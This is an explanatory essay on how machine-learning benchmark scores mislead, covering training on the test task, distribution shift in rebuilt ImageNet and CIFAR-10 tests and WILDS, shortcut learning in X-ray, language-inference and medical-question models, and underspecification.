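Developers can raise a score by training on thousands of questions similar to those in the test, without using any of the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters for 56 base models. They used GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to describe adding question-and-answer material to pretraining, or choosing training data by its effect on benchmarks.

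Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so the comparison has to allow for that. The team fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

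The team then gave every model the same extra training, or fine-tuning, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested it again. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 had looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models had scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families' scores rose with computation along much the same line.

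Memorised test items could have caused the original gap, so the team looked at two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. On these, a model's choice is usually the answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In that form, newer models had almost no advantage. When the team listed the same answers as options to choose from, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Since the questions were the same, the newer models had apparently become better at multiple choice without necessarily knowing more.

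These results cover models from 2024 and earlier and measure progress per unit of computation, so they don't rule out that newer models were better to use. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with about the same training computation, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run. The adjustment is also harder to apply to reasoning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one base model on different reasoning datasets can give substantially different scores, so the comparison depends on the choice of practice material.

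Researchers disagree about when preparing a model for a benchmark becomes contamination. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) does not count training on a benchmark's official training examples as contamination. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls their presence in pretraining "task contamination", and argues that a model which has seen 10,000 problems of one type may solve the next by something like muscle memory. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such training acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it with altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up.

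In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo agrees that training on the task is not cheating but adds that it still distorts rankings. Whether the distortion matters depends on what the reader wants to conclude from the score. An office that needs software to solve arithmetic problems like those in GSM8K benefits from a model's practice on them. Someone who takes the score as a sign of general reasoning faces a problem known from human testing. Fodor (2025) recounts in *Line Goes Up?* that coaching people on parts of an IQ test raises their scores on those parts but makes the test a poorer predictor of how they do on other tasks.

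## How accuracy and rankings change when the data change

Even if a system has never seen the test items or practised for them, and the answer key has no errors, its score describes only the population the items came from. The cases it handles in use will usually come from a different one. Researchers have measured the effect of such changes and found that accuracy often falls a long way. The ranking of competing systems usually changes less, but the old ranking can no longer predict the new one in some cases, and can even be reversed.

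### Three ways the data can differ

A data distribution gives a probability to every pair of an input $x$ and a label $y$. That probability can be split in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

$P(x)$ is how often each kind of input appears, and $P(y)$ is how common each class is. $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely each class is for a given input, and $P(x \mid y)$ describes what the members of a class look like.

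A shift in the inputs changes $P(x)$ but not the correct label for each input. An office scanner may produce greyer and less well centred digits than MNIST's, but the correct label for a seven is still 7. A shift in class frequency changes $P(y)$. MNIST has roughly equal numbers of each digit, whereas amounts of money on forms contain many zeros, so a model that is better at recognising zeros than other digits will do better on the forms than its MNIST score suggests.

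The relation between input and answer, $P(y \mid x)$, can shift from one dataset to another. Many people in continental Europe write a 1 with a long upstroke, which makes it look like an American 7. The same image can be a 1 on a German form and a 7 on an American one. A model that has learned the American convention perfectly will read the German 1 as a 7, and more American training data won't help.

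Researchers use different terms for changes in data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses "subpopulation shift" for a change in class frequency and "mechanism shift" for a change in what each class looks like. Mobile phones are an example of mechanism shift because they look very different now than they did when ImageNet's makers collected their photographs in the late 2000s. Most real changes combine several kinds of shift.

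### A different mix of easy and hard cases

Accuracy can fall even if the system remains exactly as good at every kind of case. Suppose that 99 per cent of the items in a test are easy and a system gets all of them right. The other 1 per cent are hard, and it gets 90 per cent of those right. Its accuracy is

$$0.99 \times 100\% + 0.01 \times 90\% = 99.9\%$$

If hard cases make up 20 per cent of the cases in use, the sum becomes

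$$0.80 \times 100\% + 0.20 \times 90\% = 98\%$$

The error rate has risen from 0.1 to 2 per cent, a twentyfold increase. In general, accuracy is a weighted average $\sum_g w_g a_g$, where $a_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of the cases. Anyone who knows the accuracy on each group and the mix of cases in use can calculate the accuracy for that mix, but the overall score alone is not enough.

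The result may also be imprecise. A test of 10,000 items with this mix contains only 100 hard ones, and the system gets ten of them wrong. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy on hard cases runs from about 82 to 95 per cent, so its accuracy in use could be from about 96.5 to 99.0 per cent. The uncertainty about hard cases produces a range of 2.5 points in use, compared with only 0.13 points on the test's own mix.

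Changing the mix of easy and hard items can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second system gets 99.9 per cent of the easy items and 98 per cent of the hard ones. It scores 99.88 per cent on the test, just behind the first system's 99.90. If 20 per cent of the items were hard, the second system would score 99.5 per cent and the first 98, so the first would make about four times as many errors.

### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

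Accuracy can fall a long way even when researchers try hard to match the original data. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, following the original makers' steps as closely as they could.

The 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures came from the same larger collection as the old ones, with a similar mix of search keywords in each class. Two of the researchers labelled them, a job paid students had done for the original set.

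For ImageNet, the team collected candidate pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, using only those uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw grids of 48 pictures with the definition of a class, and selected every picture that showed the class. At least ten workers saw each picture. The share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how plainly it shows the class. The grids also contained original ImageNet pictures, so the team could measure their selection frequencies too.

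For each class, the team chose ten new pictures with a similar spread of selection frequencies to the originals. For example, if 40 per cent of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, so did four of the ten new ones. They then checked the pictures by hand and removed incorrect ones. The final set had 10,000 pictures.

| Benchmark | Model | Old test (%) | New test (%) | Place, old | Place, new |
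|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet drop equalled about five years of progress. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent. For a score of 99.9 per cent, the growth in errors is more useful to know than the number of points lost.

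The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new tests as on the old ones. Models that were more accurate on the old tests also lost slightly less accuracy on the new ones. Each extra percentage point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

### Why the scores fell

Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old and new error rates into three parts:

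$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, $D$ and $D'$ are the populations they were drawn from, and $L$ is a model's error rate on each. The three bracketed terms measure overfitting to the old test set, the difference between the two populations, and random variation from sampling the new test set.

Sampling error is too small to explain the ImageNet result, because the margin of error on 10,000 pictures is at most about one percentage point. Overfitting is also an unlikely cause. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old pictures, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. (The experiment can't rule out overfitting that caused the same drop in every model.) The remaining explanation is that the old and new pictures came from different populations, even though the team had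 tried to avoid this.

To see how much the choice of pictures mattered, the team made two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidates. One contained only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other contained the ten most frequently selected pictures in each class. All three sets had correct labels.

| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
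|---|---|---|
| Matched to the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Changing the rule for choosing pictures shifted average accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the accuracy gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

Accuracy fell on the matched set even though its average selection frequency was slightly higher than the original pictures' 0.71. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall to the matching itself. Selection frequency based on ten workers is a noisy measure of how clearly a picture shows its class. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr candidates were worse on average. A Flickr picture with a high selection frequency was therefore more likely to be a mediocre picture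 that its ten workers happened to select often. As a result, matching old and new pictures by selection frequency systematically paired better pictures with worse ones.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture afresh. On average, 85.2 per cent of workers said an old picture matched its label, against 80.7 per cent for a new one. After correcting for the bias that noisy readings had introduced when the two sets were matched, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. When they repeated the matching on the original data with readings from five workers instead of ten, the fall grew from 12 to 14 points, as they would expect if noise caused the bias.

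So the models were less brittle than the first result suggested, and much of the drop came from pictures that really were harder to recognise. But the level of the score is still unreliable. Two teams followed the same recipe, yet accuracy on their tests differed by about 12 points, and it took a separate investigation to discover why. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues also found that people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones, which suggests that the new pictures were harder only for the models.

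### Tests that change the data on purpose

Other researchers have deliberately built tests that differ from the training data. ObjectNet, from 2019, varies the viewpoint, position and background of the objects it shows. Salaudeen and Hardt report that the accuracy of standard models trained on ImageNet fell by 40 to 45 per cent on this test. The result covers models from 2019 and earlier, so it does not measure what current systems can do.

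One reason for such drops is that ImageNet's pictures are unusually stereotypical. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by selecting web pictures only by their captions. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on these pictures than on ImageNet. They argue that this is because selecting pictures by looking at them favours stereotypical ones, while a caption reveals much less about how a picture looks.

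WILDS is a collection of ten datasets in which the difference between training and test data comes from a real application. In its satellite dataset, models train on images from 2002 to 2013 and classify land use in images from 2016 to 2018. Their score is their accuracy in the region of the world where they do worst. The wildlife dataset tests models on photographs from automatic cameras in new locations, where the angle, lighting and background are different. In Camelyon17, models classify small patches of tissue by whether they contain tumour. The test patches come from a hospital that is not in the training data and that stains and scans its slides differently.

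Training methods designed for shifted data have not solved the problem. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites WILDS as showing that even methods that excel on artificial shifts still have substantial gaps on real ones. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which none of these methods consistently beat ordinary training on WILDS and a similar collection, DomainBed.

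### When a better score carries over

Accuracy usually falls in a predictable way when the data shift, so a benchmark can still help in choosing between models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks. They tested each one on held-out items from the same population as its training data, and on shifted data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models often lay close to a straight line.

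The line appears most clearly on what statisticians call a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{shifted}}) \approx u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{familiar}}) + v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the same for every model. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation between 219 models. On the WILDS satellite images, it accounted for 98.4 per cent across 162 models. In most cases, training for longer, adding more data of the same kind or changing the network's settings moved a model along the line but not off it. The wildlife photographs were less regular. The figure was 88 per cent for models that had first trained on ImageNet and 54 per cent for models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different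 lines.

Recht and colleagues had earlier given a simple picture of how such a line could arise, which they offered as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Suppose each item has a difficulty $\tau$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each model has a skill $s$. The model gets the item right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. Averaging over all the items gives its accuracy:

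$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

A new test with a different $\mu$ and $\sigma$ changes every model's accuracy, but a more skilled model still scores higher than a less skilled one. Solving one test's formula for $s$ and substituting the result into the other test's formula gives the straight line above, which has a positive slope.

Suppose the new items are modestly harder, lowering every model by half a unit on the probit scale. By the same formula, a model with 90 per cent accuracy falls to about 78 per cent, and one with 99.9 per cent falls to about 99.5 per cent. The better model loses only 0.4 percentage points, but its errors become nearly five times as common, while the weaker model's errors roughly double.

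The pattern also appears in questions about text. In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) rebuilt the test for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, and added tests with passages from three other sources. Scores fell by large and similar amounts across models, but again followed a precise line. Miller concludes that this sensitivity is probably a property of the benchmark datasets, and that better algorithms alone are unlikely to remove it.

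### Rankings as the main product

The ranking of the network designs held even on ImageNot, a web-crawled dataset that Salaudeen and Hardt built as a contrast to ImageNet. None of its 1,000 classes appear in ImageNet, and a program chose the pictures by comparing their captions with the class definitions. The relative improvements of the nine designs over the oldest of them, AlexNet from 2012, also matched closely between the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.99. Salaudeen and Hardt gave every design the same tuning budget to avoid steering the result towards the order they expected.

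Accuracy ranged from about 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet and from about 40 to 60 per cent on ImageNot, whose labels are much noisier.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that benchmarks contribute to science mainly by ranking models, since accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. This explains well why ImageNet was so useful. Researchers wanted to know which network design to develop next, and designs that did well on ImageNet also worked elsewhere.

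Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every network from scratch on ImageNot, so their result concerns network designs rather than trained models. It doesn't show that a model trained on ImageNet would work on other pictures, which is what somebody buying a trained model would want to know. They also warn against extending the result to other uses of benchmarks, such as measuring a model's capabilities.

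Hardt is less confident about language models, partly because some have had more training for the test than others. Another reason is that many language benchmarks combine several tasks into one ranking, which makes the order sensitive to irrelevant changes. Suppose a benchmark ranks systems by their average place on three tasks. System A beats system B on two tasks and loses to it on the third, so A leads. Then two weaker systems enter. They finish behind both A and B on the two tasks A won, but between B and A on the third. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, and B's are 2, 2 and 1. B now leads with an average of 1.67 to A's 2, although neither system's answers have changed.

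### When the relation fails or reverses

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to the line. On Camelyon17, models with 95 per cent accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals scored from about 50 to 95 per cent on tissue from a new one. With two classes, 50 per cent is no better than guessing. A buyer who saw only the scores from familiar hospitals could not have told which models would work at the new one.

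How well a model's accuracy on the original data predicts its accuracy on changed data depends on the kind of change, in ways that are hard to foresee. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, a straight line relating the two accuracies accounted for only 44 per cent of the variation. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures, the figure rose to 93 per cent.

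On Camelyon17, higher accuracy on the hospitals in the training data can even go with lower accuracy on a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten versions of one network that the makers of WILDS had trained from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the training data. In nearly every case, further passes slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern was much clearer when they used a training method that makes the classifiers rely on different features of the images, because the classifiers' accuracies then varied more widely.

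A developer who keeps the version that scores best on familiar data would therefore keep the wrong one for the shifted data. Teney and colleagues found reversals of varying extent on four of five other datasets. They attribute these reversals to features that help on the familiar data but mislead on the shifted data, such as a background that appears with one class in training and with another in use.

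They also suggest why earlier studies had missed this. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the reversal disappeared because the differences between networks hid the smaller trend within each one. Their result is a reason for caution when choosing between versions whose scores are almost equal, which is the usual situation near 100 per cent. It does not contradict the line for models that differ widely in accuracy. *Are we done with ImageNet?* found something similar with corrected labels. ImageNet accuracy tracked accuracy on the new labels closely among the weaker half of the models, but less closely among the stronger half.

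Faulty training data can also make accuracy on shifted data fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this.

In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues argued that a healthy overall trend can hide the opposite trend in much of the data. Suppose a new model is one point less accurate than the old one on three quarters of the cases but eight points more accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 1.25 points higher. To look for such patterns, the team trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which items from the shifted data each one got right. They then used a program to search for sets of these items on which models that scored higher on familiar data did worse.

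| Dataset | Items in the shifted test | Largest set with a clear reversal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (WILDS) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour tissue, one hospital (WILDS) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Drawn sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data was 0.86 on the full set of X-rays but −0.60 on the selected 55,000 images. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

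A program searching through so many items might always find some set with the desired pattern, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested the pattern on models that had played no part in the search. They also showed that random sets of items kept the positive correlation, and that sets of the most frequently missed items had almost none. Still, the program picked its items because they show a reversal, and a user may not encounter them as a recognisable group. The final abstract is also more cautious than the earlier version, with "can be" replacing "is often" in the claim that the overall correlation is an artefact of mixing different cases.

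*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, argues that the orderly line appears on many popular benchmarks because their shifted data leave out the harmful kind of change, in which a misleading cue stops predicting the answer. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that has learned to label any animal on green grass a cow. If every cow in the test also stands on grass, the test can't reveal the problem.

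Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data, but users can't always rely on them. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail on datasets where misleading cues are strongly tied to the classes, which is where a warning of low accuracy would be most useful.

### Guiding development and certifying readiness

Much of the disagreement about benchmarks comes from using one score both to guide development and to certify a system as ready for use. Koyejo separates these two uses in *Compass and certificate*. A developer choosing between two designs needs to know only which is better, while a hospital or regulator deciding whether to allow a system needs to know whether it is good enough. Koyejo compares a benchmark to a poor thermometer that can still be a good compass, because its scores drift but often still show which system is better.

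Mistakes in the two uses also affect different people. A developer who follows a misleading score wastes a round of training, while an unready system that passes a certifying test usually harms people who had no part in the testing. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot before committing, but a regulator often can't, and it also has to expect developers to optimise for whatever test it writes into the rules. Koyejo cites interviews in which academic researchers thought public benchmarks suitable for tracking progress, while people working on products and policy often judged them inadequate for substantive decisions.

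Developers who use a benchmark to guide their work need evidence that its ranking of models is stable. They can compare the same models on a fresh test set and on a few kinds of shifted data, and check that the gaps between models are larger than chance would produce. With language models, they also need to allow for differences in how much each model was trained on the task. Accuracy scores can be off by ten points without much harm if they are off by about the same amount for every model. Koyejo adds that the stability seen on the rebuilt ImageNet does not necessarily hold for contaminated or saturated benchmarks, so researchers have to test for it on each benchmark and under each kind of change.

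Certifying a system requires evidence of its accuracy level in the place where it will work. The office that wants to read handwritten forms should test the system on a carefully labelled sample of its own forms, taken as they arrive. It should measure accuracy separately on each important kind of case, with enough hard cases for a usable estimate, so that it can recalculate overall accuracy when the mix changes. It should also set an acceptable error rate beforehand and repeat the test when the forms or the scanner change. Some regulated fields, including aviation and medical devices, already have such certificates. Koyejo writes that we mostly do not yet know how to build one for open-ended AI systems.

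## Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also get a high score by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the dataset but is not what the task is about. The essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that classified photographs of skin tumours partly by whether they included a ruler. Such a system may never have seen the test items, and its score may accurately estimate its performance on new items from the same source, but the score becomes misleading when the cue no longer predicts the answer.

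### Why held-out items do not expose a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the other two. A network could sort these pictures correctly by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. This network learned to use position. Its accuracy was very high on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to chance when position no longer indicated the shape.

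Developers usually make a test set by splitting one collection at random, so a cue in the training half is just as common in the test half. Suppose a factory collects photographs of metal parts, half of them sound and half cracked. Its inspectors put most parts they have found to be cracked under a brighter lamp before photographing them, and brightness matches the label in 99.9 per cent of the pictures. If $C$ is the class that brightness suggests and $Y$ is the label, a system that reads only brightness has an accuracy of

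$$P_{\text{dataset}}(C = Y) = 0.999, \qquad P_{\text{elsewhere}}(C = Y) = 0.60$$

A classifier that labels photographs by their brightness scores 99.9 per cent on held-out photographs from the original factory. At another factory, where brightness matches the label only 60 per cent of the time, it scores 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. A larger test set from the original factory would only give a more precise estimate of its accuracy there.

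Choosing the system with the higher test score makes the problem worse, because it can favour one that relies on brightness over one that looks for cracks. A system that looks for cracks and is right 99.5 per cent of the time at either factory would make 50 mistakes on a test of 10,000 photographs, while the brightness system would make ten. At the other factory, the crack system would still make 50 mistakes in 10,000, but the brightness system would make 4,000.

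The test set contains some evidence of the problem. Brightness points to the wrong class in ten of the 10,000 photographs. The system that relies on brightness gets all ten wrong, while the one that looks for cracks gets nearly all of them right. But these photographs account for only 0.1 percentage points of the score, and nobody would group them unless they already suspected the lamp. If brightness had always matched the label, the test would contain no such photographs.

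### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's images, but in only 1.2 per cent of the NIH's and 1.0 per cent of Indiana's. The team trained a convolutional network on combined images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on X-rays of other patients from those two sources and on the Indiana images.

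The model's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. The model reached 0.931 on new images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scored 0.861. It scored this high because about 92 per cent of the pneumonia images in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, while about 80 per cent of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. If each pneumonia image is paired with each image without pneumonia, the rule orders roughly 73 per cent of the pairs correctly. Another 25 per cent are ties, which count half, bringing the total to about 0.86.

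Within each hospital system, where this cue can't help, the jointly trained model reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Models trained on just one system did about as well on that system, at 0.802 and 0.750. So the high combined figure came largely from telling the two systems apart.

A separate network could identify the source of 99.95 per cent of NIH images, so the pneumonia model could have used the source as a cue, but this result doesn't show that it did. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. They varied the pneumonia rate in each system across the sets while keeping the overall rate at 5 per cent.

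| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's source predicted pneumonia, the better the model did on held-out images from the same sources. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough. Still, the gap between the two AUCs was too large to be chance in each of the four unbalanced sets, and it disappeared when the pneumonia rates were equal.

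### Language models that did not need the whole question

The task in natural language inference is to determine whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For two large benchmarks, SNLI and MultiNLI, paid workers were given premises and asked to write a hypothesis of each kind.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be close to impossible without the premises, but the classifier scored 67 per cent on SNLI and about 53 per cent on MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common answer would have scored about 35 per cent. It could often guess the answer from the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. They often wrote contradictions by adding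 "no" or "nobody", and neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a cause. Even "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the SNLI premises described pictures of dogs.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested stronger models, which were given both sentences, on the items the simple classifier had got right (the easy items) and those it had got wrong (the hard ones). The best model scored 86.5 per cent on SNLI overall, with 93.4 per cent on the easy items and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. The hard items may be hard for other reasons too. The model was also doing more than spotting giveaway words, since 72.7 per cent is well above chance. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways in datasets written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also worked much better on other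 models' hypotheses than on people's.

A model that reads both sentences can still take a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data, that rule is right in 2,158 cases and wrong in 261. Their test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs that target this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the wrong answer for half of these pairs. For example, it wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".

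The researchers trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, a leading language model of the time. All four were nearly always right on HANS pairs for which the rule gave the correct answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. BERT scored about 84 per cent on MultiNLI, but 0 per cent on pairs that swapped subject and object.

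McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data, and most of the models did very well on HANS. BERT's MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent, so the benchmark barely reflected the change. But when the team left some sentence types out of the added examples, BERT still relied on superficial rules for some of those types.

### Medical questions without the image

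More recent models can answer many questions about images they have not received. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of skin. The team then asked the questions again without the images.

A doctor could sometimes work out the diagnosis from the description alone, so a correct answer without the image does not necessarily come from a shortcut. The team therefore picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Many asked little more than what the diagnosis was. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

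| Questions | With image (%) | Without image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All of JAMA | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| All of NEJM | 80.9 | 67.6 |
| 175 that need the image | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| The same 175, options reordered | 70.9 | 32.0 |
| The same 175, wrong options replaced | 90.9 | 20.0 |

Random guessing among five options gives 20 per cent accuracy. The margin of error on 175 questions is about seven points, so the effect of reordering the options could be due to chance, but 37.7 per cent is clearly better than guessing. When Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, this advantage vanished. The original wrong options must therefore have helped GPT-5 to guess. It may have memorised some published questions, or learned which answer tends to be right in a familiar set of options. Including the image still raised accuracy by almost 29 points on the 175 questions.

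In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on six benchmarks when they got no images. That ratio exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 80 per cent with images would score about 25 per cent without them by guessing among four options, so it would keep 31 per cent of its accuracy without using any shortcut.

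In their other experiment, they trained a small language model that cannot process images on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On the held-out questions, it outscored all the leading models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The model was a year older than the benchmark, so its pretraining data is unlikely to have included the questions. It relied on patterns in the wording that the training and test questions shared.

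Benchmark makers can avoid much of this. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) presents 522 questions about what people infer from pictures and videos at a glance. Models must write their own answers, so they have no options to eliminate. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 per cent with the pictures and videos and 6.6 per cent without them.

### Equal scores, different models

BERT's 0 per cent on swapped subjects and objects came from a single trained model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, repeated the training 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the last layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on MultiNLI, but their scores on the swapped sentences ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

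D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with about the same held-out error. In symbols, the candidates are all the models in the set

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f : R(f) \approx R_{\min}\}$$

where $R(f)$ is again the expected error, here on the training distribution, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest the procedure can reach. A held-out score estimates $R(f)$ and nothing else. Since $R(f)$ is about the same for every model in the set, picking the top scorer is close to picking at random, however much the models differ on other data.

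D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this growth rate, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A transmission rate of 0.7 a day with two infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.25 with 20 infectious days. Both pairs of values fit the first weeks equally well, but the model predicts that about 4.5 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and about 48 per cent with the second.

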